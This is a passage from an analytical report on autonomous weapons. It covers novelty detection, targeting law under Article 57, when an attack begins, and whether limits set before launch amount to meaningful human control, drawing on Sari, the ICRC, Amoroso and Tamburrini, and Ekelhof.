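Designers can add a novelty detector, meant to make the weapon hold fire when it encounters something unfamiliar. The detector scores how closely an input resembles the training examples. If the score is too low, the monitor blocks the firing circuit and the fail-safe default takes over.

The simplest detector uses the recogniser's own confidence, but neural networks can give high scores to things unlike anything in their training. Other detectors measure how far an input lies from the training examples, or compare several separately trained recognisers and block firing when they disagree. Researchers often set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, then measure what percentage of unfamiliar inputs also pass. A result of 20% means the detector stops four unfamiliar inputs out of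 five.

A detector with that result could substantially reduce wrongful engagements in the smoke. If it also stops 80% of them, the effective value of q falls from 0.05 to 0.01, and the chance of an error on the tight mission falls from 68% to about 20%. It would have to stop 90% to restore the original 11%.

The assumption is generous, though. A van that the recogniser classifies as a tank with high confidence often has readings that closely resemble a tank's, so the detector may classify them as familiar too. If the detector stops 80% of all unfamiliar vehicles but only 40% of those that the recogniser mistakes for targets, q falls only to 0.03, and the risk is about 50%. Engineers need to measure how many dangerous mistakes the detector stops, because a high success rate with strange but harmless pictures is much less informative.

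Testers also have to choose the unfamiliar examples. If a recogniser was trained only on vehicles, a detector may reliably flag pictures of animals as unfamiliar but do far worse with a new model of van. Its measured error rate therefore applies only to the kinds of unfamiliar example that the testers thought of. As before, the 3/n rule means that 600 detections without a miss put the miss rate below about 0.5% with 95% confidence, but only for conditions like those in the test.

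False alarms are a smaller problem for a loitering munition. If 1% of vehicles are unfamiliar and the detector flags 80% of those and 5% of familiar vehicles, only about one flag in seven is correct. The false alarms make the munition pass up some genuine targets, which is usually tolerable. A bigger worry is that commanders will loosen the threshold if smoke makes every munition return without firing. An enemy who learns about the detector can also use smoke to keep the munitions from firing, although that is preferable to causing them to hit a bus.

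Holding fire is much less attractive for a missile defence battery. Patriot's criteria treated the Tornado's failure to answer the IFF challenge as one sign of a hostile missile, rather than as missing information. That made some sense, since a real anti-radiation missile would not have replied either. A rule against firing without positive identification would have saved the Tornado but left the crew exposed to an actual missile. If the crew really had a minute, waiting a little longer to see how the flight path developed was probably the better choice.

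Novelty detection mainly helps with unfamiliar sensor readings. It does little when the situation changes but the readings don't, as with the tank that looks the same after the ceasefire. The tank towing the bus is also recognisable as a tank, and although a detector might flag the tow rope, there is no particular reason to expect it to. A skilled enemy will try to make his decoy look as ordinary as possible. A detector is worth having on a weapon that can safely hold fire, but like the other onboard checks, it does not justify widening the limits.

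### People make mistakes in novel situations too

The better reply is that people also make mistakes, as when the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner. A weapon that sometimes hits the wrong vehicle despite its limits may still be preferable to a frightened or exhausted person who does so more often.

On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a friendly F/A-18F over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Nobody died. The investigation summarised in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributed the incident to a lack of joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the strike group. Task & Purpose, a military news outlet, reported that investigators considered the incident preventable and thought physiological and psychological factors might have impaired the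 sailors' understanding of what was happening. Friendly jets often fly near their own carrier, so the case suggests that people can fail badly even when little about the situation is new.

These accidents show that leaving a decision to a human doesn't guarantee a correct one, but they don't show that a machine would have done better. Showing that would require comparing people and machines on the same unfamiliar cases with the same information, which a count of accidents doesn't do. Accidents become known because something went wrong, whereas a sailor who looks twice at a radar contact and doesn't fire rarely makes the news. Task & Purpose does mention that the Gettysburg tracked a third friendly aircraft without firing at it, but such details usually become public only because of the shots that people did fire.

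Drones that run the same software can also all make the same mistake. Suppose 100 drones each meet one van of an unfamiliar model. If human pilots each have an independent 10% chance of mistaking the van for a target, they will hit about 10 vans and almost never more than 20. If identical software controls the drones instead and has a 5% chance of misreading that model, either every drone will make the mistake or none will. The average falls to 5 vans, but there is a 5% chance that the drones hit all 100.

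Capping each drone at one engagement does not help. An army could instead launch ten drones, have someone examine the results and only then launch the rest. This takes longer and gives up surprise, and it works only if someone can see what the first ten hit.

Human errors are not fully independent either. The operators who tracked the F/A-18 reinforced one another's mistake, and the Patriot crews had all learned the same habits. But people outside the batteries could learn of the shootdown and stop the firing, as the Air Force did. A weapon that has lost contact cannot receive an order to stop, so it will repeat the error until it reaches a limit.

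People can also use information that no sensor was set up to detect. A pilot watching the tank pull the bus from the river can understand what he is seeing even if he has never read a rule about it, but he needs time and a decent picture. Hawley doubts that people can do this reliably after hours of watching an automated system, because he thinks humans are very poor at this kind of monitoring. A fair comparison therefore depends heavily on whether the person is actively choosing targets or waiting to interrupt a machine.

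For a weapon beyond all contact, a human operator may not be an option. A commander considering a minefield, for example, cannot have a sailor operate each mine. He can lay the mines, use a different weapon whose target a person selects, or not attack. If a weapon makes fewer errors than people do in well-tested conditions, that is a good reason to use it in those conditions. Its accuracy there is a much weaker reason to use it in untested conditions, where not attacking often deserves closer consideration.

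## Legal duties that continue after launch

A commander who activates a weapon that will choose its own target must judge the attack without knowing what it will hit. Most of the precautions the law requires, however, concern particular targets. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, those who plan or decide on an attack must take every feasible step to check that the target is a military objective. They must not launch the attack if they expect excessive civilian harm. If it turns out later that the target is not a military objective, or that the harm would be excessive, they must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend the attack. Customary law contains the same duties, so they also bind countries that never joined the treaty.

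The ICRC thinks a commander must complete all these legal duties at activation, because only humans may judge whether an attack is lawful and no human intervenes later. On this view, the commander must be satisfied in advance that every strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, argues in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that a commander cannot complete all these duties at activation, because there is no particular target to verify at that point.

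### Verifying the target

Sari divides verification into four elements:

- Gathering information about the possible target and its surroundings.
- Assessing how reliable that information is, including whether the enemy may have planted it.
- Legal characterisation, which means deciding whether the target meets the definition of a military objective and whether any other rule protects it.
- Singling out the target, which Sari calls individuation. This means confirming that the thing about to be hit is the thing that the other three steps were about.

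A commander can decide before launch that mobile rocket launchers, as a class, are military objectives. That decision doesn't show whether the object in front of the sensor is a rocket launcher or a lorry, and Sari argues that the duty to verify concerns this particular object. The treaty refers to verifying "the objectives to be attacked", and a 1958 draft required attackers to make sure these were "duly identified". Courts have read the law the same way. When the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal tried a commander for the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, it looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. A general claim that enemy forces might have been inside the walls was not enough.

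Military practice also supports Sari. NATO staff may approve a target from a folder of intelligence days or weeks before anyone attacks it, but the people carrying out the strike must still positively identify the target immediately beforehand. Britain's military manual requires constant review of target lists and gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective when the unit moves out. Sari concludes that verification ends only with the identification made immediately before the strike. A weapon that picks its own target makes that identification after launch.

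None of these precedents involved a weapon choosing its own target, so they do not settle who or what may carry out the last step. But they are good evidence that approving a category is not enough.

Limits set before launch can still help a lot with verification, mainly by making a match more likely to be correct. In the earlier example of 2 tanks and 200 civilian vehicles, a match had only a 47% chance of being a tank. If the commander chooses an area with 2 tanks and 20 civilian vehicles, the same software approves on average 1.8 tanks and 0.2 civilian vehicles, so a match has a 90% chance of being a tank.

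Countries disagree about how sure an attacker must be. Norway's manual requires that the target be more likely than not lawful, while France and Spain require reasonable certainty. In the first mission, an approved vehicle has only a 47% chance of being a lawful target, which fails even Norway's test, although every approved vehicle scored above 0.95. The second mission passes Norway's test and might meet the standard of reasonable certainty. Sari thinks no fixed threshold exists, and that the required certainty depends on the military advantage and the danger of a mistake. The area limit makes matches in general more likely to be lawful targets, but something still has to examine the particular vehicle and decide.

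### Two ways of dividing the work

Sari describes two configurations based on Israeli weapons. In the first, modelled on the Harpy, the weapon circles over an assigned area, compares the radar emissions it picks up with a library of hostile signatures, and dives on the radar if they match. If the radar switches off before impact, the weapon aborts the attack.

Sari's second example is based on the SPICE-250, a guided bomb trained in advance to recognise a type of target. Normally a pilot assigns each bomb its target. Sari imagines a more independent version that searches an area for mobile air defences and self-propelled guns, ranks the targets it finds and distributes its attacks among them.

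| Element | Modelled on the Harpy | Modelled on the SPICE-250 |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People compile the signatures; the weapon listens for emissions | People prepare the target profiles; the weapon searches with its sensors |
| Assessing reliability | People set the required confidence; the weapon tests each match | The same, but the weapon matches learned visual features |
| Legal characterisation | People complete it before launch | People complete it before launch, unless the weapon later adjusts its own profiles |
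| Singling out the target | The weapon does this and strikes at once | The weapon ranks the candidates, picks one and tracks it until impact |

In both cases people decide which categories are lawful targets and leave the weapon to determine which objects belong to them. Sari considers the Harpy's share modest because it recognises its target by the same feature that defines the category, a hostile radar emission. The second weapon has to rely on visual features that are only correlated with being, say, an air-defence vehicle, and has to track the right object from detection to impact. If it revises its profiles as it learns, it may in effect change the legal decision that people made.

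Sari may rate the Harpy a little too favorably. A signature identifies a model of radar, and two countries can own the same model. If a neutral country's radar is transmitting inside the search area, the weapon can match the signature correctly and still attack an unlawful target. The area limit would have to exclude that radar, which requires someone to know where it is.

These configurations are thought experiments based largely on manufacturers' descriptions. They show which legal tasks are left to the weapon, but not how well it performs them.

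### Judging proportionality without a target

Judging proportionality requires estimating both the civilian harm and the military advantage, and both depend on the target. Suppose a weapon will attack one of three enemy radars. Attacking the first, in an empty field, would kill no civilians. Attacking the second, beside a farm, would kill 2, and attacking the third, on the roof of an apartment block, would kill 40. The average of 14 doesn't help the commander, because none of the three strikes would kill 14 people. In the ICRC's view, the commander may launch the weapon only if all three strikes would be lawful.

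If the person setting the search area knows about an apartment block, he can exclude it. But if the target radars are mobile, one may move next to an apartment block after launch. Requiring that there be no civilians in the area would remove most of the difficulty, as long as the area stays free of them.

The military advantage of an attack can also change after launch. Destroying a radar before friendly aircraft fly past may save their crews, but destroying it after they have landed may achieve little. A time limit can end the search when the aircraft are due home, but if the raid is cancelled ten minutes after the weapon loses contact, the limit stays the same.

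Sari goes further than the ICRC here. He argues that the proportionality rule applies only once there is a specific target, so after activation if the weapon does the choosing. The same holds for the duty, when several targets offer a similar advantage, to choose the one whose attack endangers civilians least. He sees three ways to comply:

1. The weapon can send its sensor data to people, who make the judgement.
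2. The weapon can make the judgement itself.
3. The weapon can break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians, so that the question never arises.

The first option is impossible without a communications link. The second requires judgements that, Sari reports, almost everyone agrees current AI cannot make. The remaining option, breaking off the attack, makes the weapon much less useful and works only if the weapon notices the civilians. Sari adds that avoiding every risk to civilian property is harder still, since even a remote radar may stand next to a barn.

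### Calling off the attack

Suppose headquarters learns five minutes into a fifteen-minute mission that refugees have entered the search area. With a working link, an operator can call the weapon off. Without one, the danger lasts until the time limit expires ten minutes later. A shorter limit would help, but no preset limit can respond to information that arrives after launch.

Some governments think designers can build part of the precautions into the weapon. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm research institute, the United States and France have suggested features such as fail-safe and self-destruct mechanisms. Other governments reply that the duties belong to people and that preset mechanisms cannot replace their judgement.

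The ICRC takes the second view, arguing that instructions issued in advance are never sufficient precautions on their own, because the duty to cancel or suspend an attack continues while it is under way. A self-deactivation mechanism doesn't fulfil that duty by itself either. However, if an operator cannot monitor and stop the weapon, the ICRC insists that the weapon must have a mechanism to destroy or neutralise it, with self-deactivation as a back-up.

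A timer that ends a weapon's permission to attack has one legal advantage over having the weapon wait for contact to return. If contact returns and the operator gives the weapon a new target profile, SIPRI notes that it may be hard to tell whether he is resuming a suspended attack or starting a new one, and a new attack presumably requires new legal assessments. If the permission expired during the interruption, he has to make a new decision anyway.

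### What counts as one attack

The duties in Article 57 apply to "attacks". Additional Protocol I defines these as acts of violence against the adversary, but does not specify when an attack begins or ends. The timing hardly matters for a rifle shot, but it greatly affects when the duties apply to a weapon that searches for nine hours and can strike several times.

Suppose such a weapon destroys ten radars. Nine of the strikes harm no civilians, but the tenth kills twelve beside a radar of little importance. If the whole mission is one attack, the commander weighs the twelve deaths against the advantage of destroying all ten radars. If each engagement is a separate attack, he has to weigh them against the advantage of destroying that one radar.

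The broad reading is therefore more permissive about proportionality, but it also extends the attacker's duty to cancel or suspend the attack when circumstances change. If the attack lasts nine hours, so does that duty. The Protocol also limits how much a commander can group together, since it forbids bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town as a single objective.

In a 2019 paper that SIPRI quotes, the United States argued that a single firing may be only one part of an attack, and that activating a weapon may not be an attack. The second claim seems right for a ship's missile defence system, which may run for days without anything to shoot at. It is less convincing for a munition searching over a village, where anyone driving a vehicle that resembles the target is in danger.

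SIPRI suggests that an attack might begin either when someone comes into direct danger or when a human act sets the violence in motion. The rules on mines support the second reading, since they apply when soldiers place a mine rather than when somebody steps on it. For an autonomous weapon, the closest equivalent to placing a mine is activation. SIPRI allows a possible exception for a weapon that its crew activates far from the area it will search and that starts searching only when it arrives.

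The ICRC combines elements of both readings by counting each engagement as a separate attack but treating all of them as beginning at activation. The commander must therefore justify each possible strike separately, and a person is present when every attack begins. But if several munitions search for radars as part of one coordinated assault on an air-defence system, the ICRC allows the commander to judge the advantage of each strike in light of the whole assault, provided the assault has defined limits.

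Placing the start of an attack at activation avoids a problem with the narrowest reading, on which an attack begins only when the weapon fires. No human is in contact with the weapon at that moment, so if a human had to make the legal assessment then, such weapons could never be lawful. But the ICRC's argument is partly circular, because it relies on the premise that humans must make the assessments and can make them only at activation. Someone who thinks a machine may make part of the assessment has less reason to accept that starting point.

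### The law requires only what is feasible

The best reply to Sari is that Article 57 never required certainty. When governments negotiated the treaty in the 1970s, one draft would have obliged attackers to "ensure" that they had properly identified their targets. Britain objected that such an absolute duty was unrealistic, and the negotiators settled on a duty to do everything feasible. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, given both humanitarian and military considerations. A commander who has studied the area, tested the profile and set tight limits may have done everything anyone can do. The law requires nothing more once the link is gone, because no further step is feasible.

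Existing weapons appear to support this. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, and many missiles find their target after the crew can no longer stop them. Marco Sassòli, whom Sari quotes, accepts that planners can be far from the attack in time and place if they define the parameters and make sure the machine has the information it needs to apply them. Armies have also used the Harpy and sea mines for decades, and most governments have not concluded that such weapons are unlawful in themselves.

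The comparison with shells and missiles is weaker than it looks, because a crew that fires at a particular radar has already verified that radar. The missile's seeker only has to find it again. The situation may change in flight, but the crew knew what it was attacking. The commander of a searching munition has approved only a description of a target. If a commander sets a missile's seeker to accept any radar of a certain type within a wide area, that missile is an autonomous weapon too, and it no longer supports the comparison.

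Feasibility also applies to the choice of weapon. The ICRC argues that an attacker cannot use a weapon's limitations to excuse a missing precaution if another available weapon would have made the precaution possible. This seems right, since otherwise an army could buy weapons without radios to escape the duty to call off attacks. The argument that calling off an attack was not feasible is therefore strong when the enemy jams every available link, and much weaker when the army merely wanted to save on operators. It still has some force in the second case, because the law lets commanders consider competing demands on scarce resources.

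Sari accepts much of this reasoning but does not conclude that autonomous weapons are unlawful. He thinks the duty continues after launch, but a machine may carry it out if it can verify targets well enough and the military benefit outweighs the likely humanitarian harm. Where people can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine, the law requires them to do so, other things being equal. The law may not require human verification if the delay it causes would destroy the military advantage.

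Sari argues that if only humans may make the legal judgements, no autonomous weapon can ever be lawful, because part of verification cannot happen before the weapon finds a target. Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti accept that conclusion, but the ICRC does not. To avoid it, Sari argues, the ICRC has to let machines make some of the judgements.

The ICRC can partly answer Sari's objection. If a commander knows that a stretch of sea contains only enemy warships, he has in effect checked everything that a munition sent there could strike, and the weapon's final identification adds little. Strict limits can make other missions more like this one, which is why the ICRC wants them. But the answer works only if the commander's knowledge stays accurate until the strike. On a road with ordinary traffic, he relies mainly on the weapon to identify the target, and Sari's objection is hard to avoid.

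### A crew that surrenders after launch

At noon, a drone with no communications link to its operators takes off, programmed to attack one tank inside a square of open country before 12:15. At 12:05, a tank crew in the square stops, turns the gun backwards and climbs onto the hull with raised hands. At 12:08, the drone finds the tank and strikes it.

The drone has obeyed every limit. The target was a tank inside the square, the deadline had not passed, and this was the only engagement. But the crew was surrendering, and the law forbids attacks on people who surrender. If the crew had walked 200 metres away, destroying the empty tank would probably have been lawful. The target profile doesn't include the crew's gesture of surrender or their distance from the tank, though the lawfulness of the attack depends on both.

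A five-minute limit would have saved this crew, but not a crew that surrendered after three minutes. An onboard system would have difficulty recognising surrender. According to the ICRC, there is no single agreed signal. Belgium and France treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a wish to negotiate. To a sensor, a soldier putting down his weapon and raising his hands may look much like one about to lift his weapon to his shoulder.

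The Protocol protects people whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as out of the fight. A gunner 20 kilometres away therefore usually breaks no rule if a crew surrenders while his shell is in the air. A defender of the drone could again compare it to artillery, but the drone had a camera pointed at the tank just before it struck, and a person watching the picture might well have recognised the surrender. It is unclear whether an attacker is legally expected to recognise what his unattended camera could show, and the answer may depend largely on whether he could have used a weapon with someone watching.

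The ICRC argues against any autonomous weapon that targets people, partly because surrender is hard to recognise. A soldier can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds by surrendering, falling unconscious or being too badly wounded to fight. A civilian's protection can depend on motive. For example, a civilian who steals weapons from a base to help the enemy loses protection while taking part, but one who steals them to sell keeps it. Sensors cannot detect that difference from body heat and movement. The ICRC also warns that large numbers of such weapons could kill everyone in a unit, including those trying to surrender, which may violate the rule against fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

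The ICRC therefore proposes to prohibit autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents people. One precedent is the ban on anti-personnel mines, which most countries accepted while keeping anti-vehicle mines. The ICRC also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire such autonomous weapons.

Those who regard compliance as a technical matter reply that a machine able to recognise surrender reliably would remove much of the legal objection. This is a fair criticism of the argument from IHL, though nobody has shown that such a machine exists, and the ICRC also has moral reasons for the ban. More awkwardly, the ban would not have saved the tank crew, because the drone's profile described a tank and the proposed rule would still allow such a weapon. Weapons aimed at vehicles encounter surrendering people less often than weapons aimed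 at soldiers, but they are no better at recognising them.

### The bus that carried troops

The other case comes from the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. An army uses a civilian bus to transport soldiers, and the bus returns to purely civilian use before the weapon strikes. For example, the soldiers might be on board at 10:00, when the commander activates the weapon, and get off at 10:20. The weapon might then find the bus at 10:40, when it is full of shoppers.

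An object counts as a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The bus passed this test at 10:00 but failed it at 10:40, even if the commander had excellent information and a photograph of the bus, and the weapon identified it correctly.

This complicates Sari's division of labour, in which people complete the legal characterisation before launch and the weapon only has to single out an object. That division works for a radar or a tank, whose character rarely changes. The legal characterisation of the bus goes out of date, so someone or something would have to repeat it just before the strike by finding out who is on board.

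A time limit protects the passengers only if it expires before the soldiers get off, and the commander is unlikely to know when that will be. An area limit helps if the area includes the route to the front but not the town. Limiting the weapon to one engagement does not protect the passengers in this case.

Under international humanitarian law, an object can be a military objective by its nature, location, purpose or use. A tank qualifies by nature, a hill by location, a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross by purpose, and a bus carrying soldiers by use. The ICRC argues that the last three depend on circumstances that can change quickly, or on intentions that no sensor can measure. It therefore proposes restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military objectives by nature. Neither this restriction nor the ICRC's proposed ban on using autonomous weapons to target people was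 in the draft report that governments were discussing in August 2026.

This proposal deals with its hard case more completely than the other does. If the commander may not program the weapon to attack buses, it should not matter when the soldiers get off the bus. The weapon could still mistake a bus for an armoured vehicle, but outdated information from the commander would no longer cause it to attack one.

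A tank's legal status can still change under the rule. Destroying a wreck in a scrapyard, for example, offers no military advantage, and the ICRC claims only that the risk is significantly lower. An army following the rule would lose little against an enemy that fights from tanks and warships. But if the enemy moves in pickup trucks and borrowed buses, the army would have to use weapons for which a person chooses each vehicle, even where jamming makes that difficult.

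## Whether limits set in advance amount to human control

An army that has no contact with its weapon may still claim to control it. People decided where the weapon may search, for how long, for what kind of target and how often it may strike. On this view, those decisions are human control that simply comes early. The argument has three premises:

1. Human control matters because it keeps the effects of force within what a person has judged acceptable.
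2. Limits fixed before activation keep the effects of force within what a person has judged acceptable.
3. Where nobody can contact the weapon, no stronger control is available.

What this report calls the substitution argument is the view that pre-set limits provide enough human control where nobody can contact the weapon, because they take the place of a person who can approve or stop each engagement.

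The argument that pre-set limits amount to human control has some merit, since gunners control their guns although they cannot call back a shell. But it is odd for the argument to rely on the lack of stronger control. If limits keep the effects of force within what a person has judged acceptable, they are enough even for a weapon with a perfect radio link. The lack of an alternative matters only if limits do this imperfectly, and in that case they could be the best control available and still be too little.

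### What human control is for

In 2013 the organisation Article 36 began to argue for "meaningful human control" over attacks, and many governments took an interest in the phrase. Part of its appeal is that it is vague enough for people who disagree to use it, according to Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* (2019). They try to make it more definite by asking what the human is there to do, and they find three jobs:

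- **Fail-safe:** the human prevents breaches of IHL, such as an attack on a civilian bus.
- **Accountability:** the human's involvement makes it possible to hold someone responsible for an unlawful attack.
- **Moral agency:** a person, and not a machine, decides about other people's lives, bodies and property.

The substitution argument covers only the fail-safe role of human control, and limits fill only part of that role. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite tests in which researchers deliberately fooled machine-learning systems into mistakes that a human operator would easily have noticed. A limit on area or time gives the weapon fewer chances to make such mistakes, but does not correct the ones it still makes.

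Accountability is harder to assess because criminal law requires a guilty state of mind, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. If a munition hits an ambulance inside its permitted area, the commander can say he relied on the test results, the programmers can say they met the specification, and the manufacturer can say it did not choose the area. Amoroso and Tamburrini fear that nobody would be criminally liable for an attack that would have been a crime if a person had chosen the target. The state could compensate the victims, but that would not punish anyone.

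This worry seems overstated for honest mistakes, since a pilot who mistakes an ambulance for an army truck usually commits no war crime either. It is more serious when a person looking at the same picture would have been reckless to fire. The philosopher Susanne Burri argues that a conscientious commander launches such a weapon only where she can establish that the harm it does will be permissible, and that a commander who launches it anywhere else is responsible for the result.

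Pre-set limits make it easier to hold a commander responsible, because an order that names the area, the hour and the type of target records what the commander accepted. They help most when they are tight. If the area is very wide, the commander can plausibly say that nobody could have foreseen that a particular vehicle would be on a particular road. A court would then have to treat the choice of such a wide area as the offence, and it is uncertain whether a court would do so.

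### Five levels of control

Amoroso and Tamburrini turn the three jobs into a policy, using five levels of control that they adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses which to attack.
3. A program selects the target, but a person must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can stop it.
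5. A program selects and attacks targets according to goals that people set during planning or activation, with no further human involvement.

By default, a person would have to choose the target, as in the top two levels. Governments could agree on exceptions through rules about what a weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. For example, a supervisor with a veto might be enough for a system that defends an occupied site or vehicle against incoming missiles. A program might select a target that planners have already identified and mapped, but a person would still have to approve the attack. Weapons that loiter, learn or operate in swarms are less predictable, which is a reason to insist on the default.

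A weapon with pre-set limits and no contact is at the lowest level on this list, which Amoroso and Tamburrini consider incompatible with meaningful human control. In later work, they allowed a narrow exception for weapons that operate in such a small area and for such a short time that the choice of target can reliably be traced to a person.

A flat ban on the lowest level of human control would prohibit the CAPTOR mine, which sat in deep water with nothing civilian nearby to hit. A supervisor seems unlikely to have made it safer. A defender of the ban could still argue that nobody decided to kill the particular crew that came within range. The default itself seems sensible, because whoever wants less control has to justify it and persuade other countries.

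### Deciding about people before they appear

The objection from dignity develops the point about moral agency. In a 2019 policy note by Maya Brehm, Article 36 objects to weapons that treat the people they may harm as something to be "factored" into a process fixed beforehand. Those who decide on an attack can always choose not to attack, even if the person in front of them fits the description of a lawful target. For instance, a soldier may spare a sleeping enemy conscript. A weapon that attacks whatever matches its profile removes that choice, because the earlier decision already binds everyone involved.

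Better sensors do not answer this objection, since it applies even when the weapon correctly identifies an enemy soldier. Tighter limits do not directly answer it either. They reduce the number of people whose deaths someone has decided in advance, but that decision still comes before anyone has considered those people.

Burri replies that a lion shows no disrespect to its prey, and that an armed robot following its program shows none either. This comparison seems to miss the point, because the objection is to the person who deploys the robot. Artillery is a harder case for the objection, because a gunner who shells a trench does not consider each soldier in it. If that were enough to violate dignity, most modern warfare would violate it.

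A narrower version of the objection still holds. The gunner decided to attack the people in that trench that afternoon and could have decided otherwise, while a commander whose munition searches all day for soldiers has decided in advance to attack whichever soldiers it finds. The objection is weak against a system that shoots down missiles, stronger against a weapon that attacks crewed tanks, and strongest against a weapon that searches for people. Article 36 itself accepts that attacks on objects may be justifiable in limited circumstances.

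Article 36 also sees a danger in clearing civilians out of an area so that autonomous weapons can operate there. Soldiers may come to expect anyone who remains to show that he is not a target, although the law puts that burden on the attacker. A farmer who goes back for his cattle would be in an especially bad position because he has no way to show a sensor that he is a civilian. At sea, far from shipping lanes, nobody has to leave, so the problem hardly arises.

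### Bounding an outcome and judging it

A parent who gives a teenager a payment card with a £100 limit has capped the teenager's spending but has not approved every purchase below £100, and might object strongly to a £15 bottle of vodka. Similarly, a commander who allows a munition one strike inside a square has limited the damage, but the munition could hit a tank, which the commander would accept, or a bus, which the commander would not.

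Limits therefore keep the effects of force within what a person has judged acceptable only if that person would accept everything the limits permit. This can be true on a stretch of sea that contains only enemy warships. On an ordinary road, the limits permit many strikes that the commander would reject, and some that he has never imagined, such as the attack on the tank towing a bus out of a flooded river.

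A defender of limits can say that this asks too much. Commanders rarely know exactly what will happen, so they judge risks. In the tightly limited mission described earlier, a commander might decide that destroying a rocket launcher is worth an 11% risk of a wrongful engagement. Even if he is wrong, he has made a judgement that takes the bad outcomes into account as well as the good ones.

This is a good defence as long as the risk stays close to what the commander thought it was. He had accepted a risk of 11%, but smoke raised it to 68%, which nobody had accepted.

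The commander also cannot act on a change of mind. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. They argue that whoever is in control must be able to keep resetting those goals and must have a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. Their preprint is about AI and society in general, but the definition fits this case well. A munition without a radio may have an excellent loop of its own, but the commander can no longer reset its goal.

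On this definition, a time limit sets how long the commander goes without control. After fifteen minutes the munition has stopped, and he can choose a new goal for the next munition. Chin and colleagues write that people can lose control at a low level and keep it at a higher one. An army may have no control over one munition for fifteen minutes and still control its campaign, though this helps the army more than it helps civilians the munition might hit in that time, such as passengers on a bus.

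### Impossible, or only unwanted

A commander can exercise stronger control than pre-set limits provide by not using the weapon. He can wait, use another weapon or give up the attack. All three options keep the effects of force within what he has judged acceptable, though they may let the enemy escape.

Whether the best available control is enough depends on what happens if nobody acts. A surgeon in a tent without sterile equipment may reasonably remove a burst appendix, since the patient will otherwise die, but should not perform cosmetic surgery there, even if there is no better place within a hundred miles. A ship under missile attack faces a similar emergency to the patient with the burst appendix. An army that wants to search a district for enemy trucks usually doesn't, although it can when its own soldiers are under fire.

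Direct control is also possible more often than people claim. It is impossible for a seabed mine, but an army that has too few operators, or that left out a data link to save money, chose to do without it. Control may be impossible by the time of launch, but only because of a choice made years earlier.

There can be strong reasons to give up control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, warn in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that the military advantage of speed may influence decisions about how much human judgement is acceptable. In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer (2021) calls the military value of autonomy "hard to forego" while arms control is in such poor shape. That does not make autonomy unavoidable, and Sauer thinks the strategic and ethical risks outweigh its military value.

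Militaries can sometimes regain control of a weapon. An earlier version of Britain's Brimstone missile could only search for its own targets, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement to modify the missiles so that a person could select the target with a laser. The missile had lacked that control because of its design. A laser would not give people similar control over a seabed mine.

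Giving up control for an advantage can be acceptable. A drone that needs less supervision, for example, may save soldiers' lives. But anyone who defends such a trade has to show that the advantage is worth the extra risk to civilians. Assuming that no stronger control is available would let them skip that step.

### Control spread across the targeting process

Defenders of pre-set limits can fairly complain that critics compare autonomous weapons with an idealised soldier who sees his target and decides. Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who spoke with more than 50 military practitioners, describes a routine mission that looks nothing like this. Her account appears in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), an ICRC blog post that gives her own views and not the organisation's.

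An F-16 pilot has orders to bomb a military compound at night in heavy rain. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the target, its coordinates, an estimate of civilian harm and a list of recommended weapons. Once the compound is within range, a computer suggests when to release the satellite-guided bombs. The pilot presses the switch, and the bombs steer themselves to the coordinates. The pilot does not gather intelligence about the compound or carry out a legal analysis, and typically never sees the compound. If the risk to civilians is low, the pilot may not have to ask permission to strike.

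If control means that the person at the trigger sees and understands the target, this mission lacks it, even though a human is in the cockpit. Ekelhof thinks it is a mistake to look only at the pilot, because intelligence officers, lawyers and a commander have already examined the compound and approved the attack. She suggests asking whether the military organisation as a whole controls the important decisions about targets.

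Ekelhof (2018) starts from the same idea in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* and examines NATO's procedures in detail. Political leaders approve broad sets of targets, and the commander turns their objectives into military tasks. Staff then investigate possible targets, check that each is valid and put them in order of priority before choosing a weapon. She estimates that intelligence personnel do about 85 to 90% of the targeting work. She concludes that autonomous technology could reduce human control over this process, or increase it by giving people a better picture of the situation.

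Roorda (2015) goes further in *NATO's targeting process*. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's summary, Roorda argues that an autonomous weapon can remain under sufficient control with nobody involved at the moment of attack, as long as commanders followed a proper targeting procedure before launch. An essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law similarly takes human control to mean all the structures people create to manage the conduct of war.

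These views give considerable support to pre-set limits. Choosing the area, the time and the type of target is part of planning, and Ekelhof's example of the pilot shows that the last person involved need not see what the bomb will hit. But in her example, other people had identified that particular compound, whereas nobody has identified the particular vehicle that a searching munition strikes. Amoroso and Tamburrini make much the same criticism of the Dutch government, which treated planning as the stage where humans exercise control. They consider this approach largely unhelpful for targets that turn up unexpectedly, and deeply problematic where civilians are present.

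In Ekelhof's mission, people could also intervene for longer, because headquarters could radio the pilot to turn back at any time before the weapon's release. Without a pilot or a radio, the planning would have been identical, but nobody could have called off the attack.

### Tracking reasons and tracing responsibility

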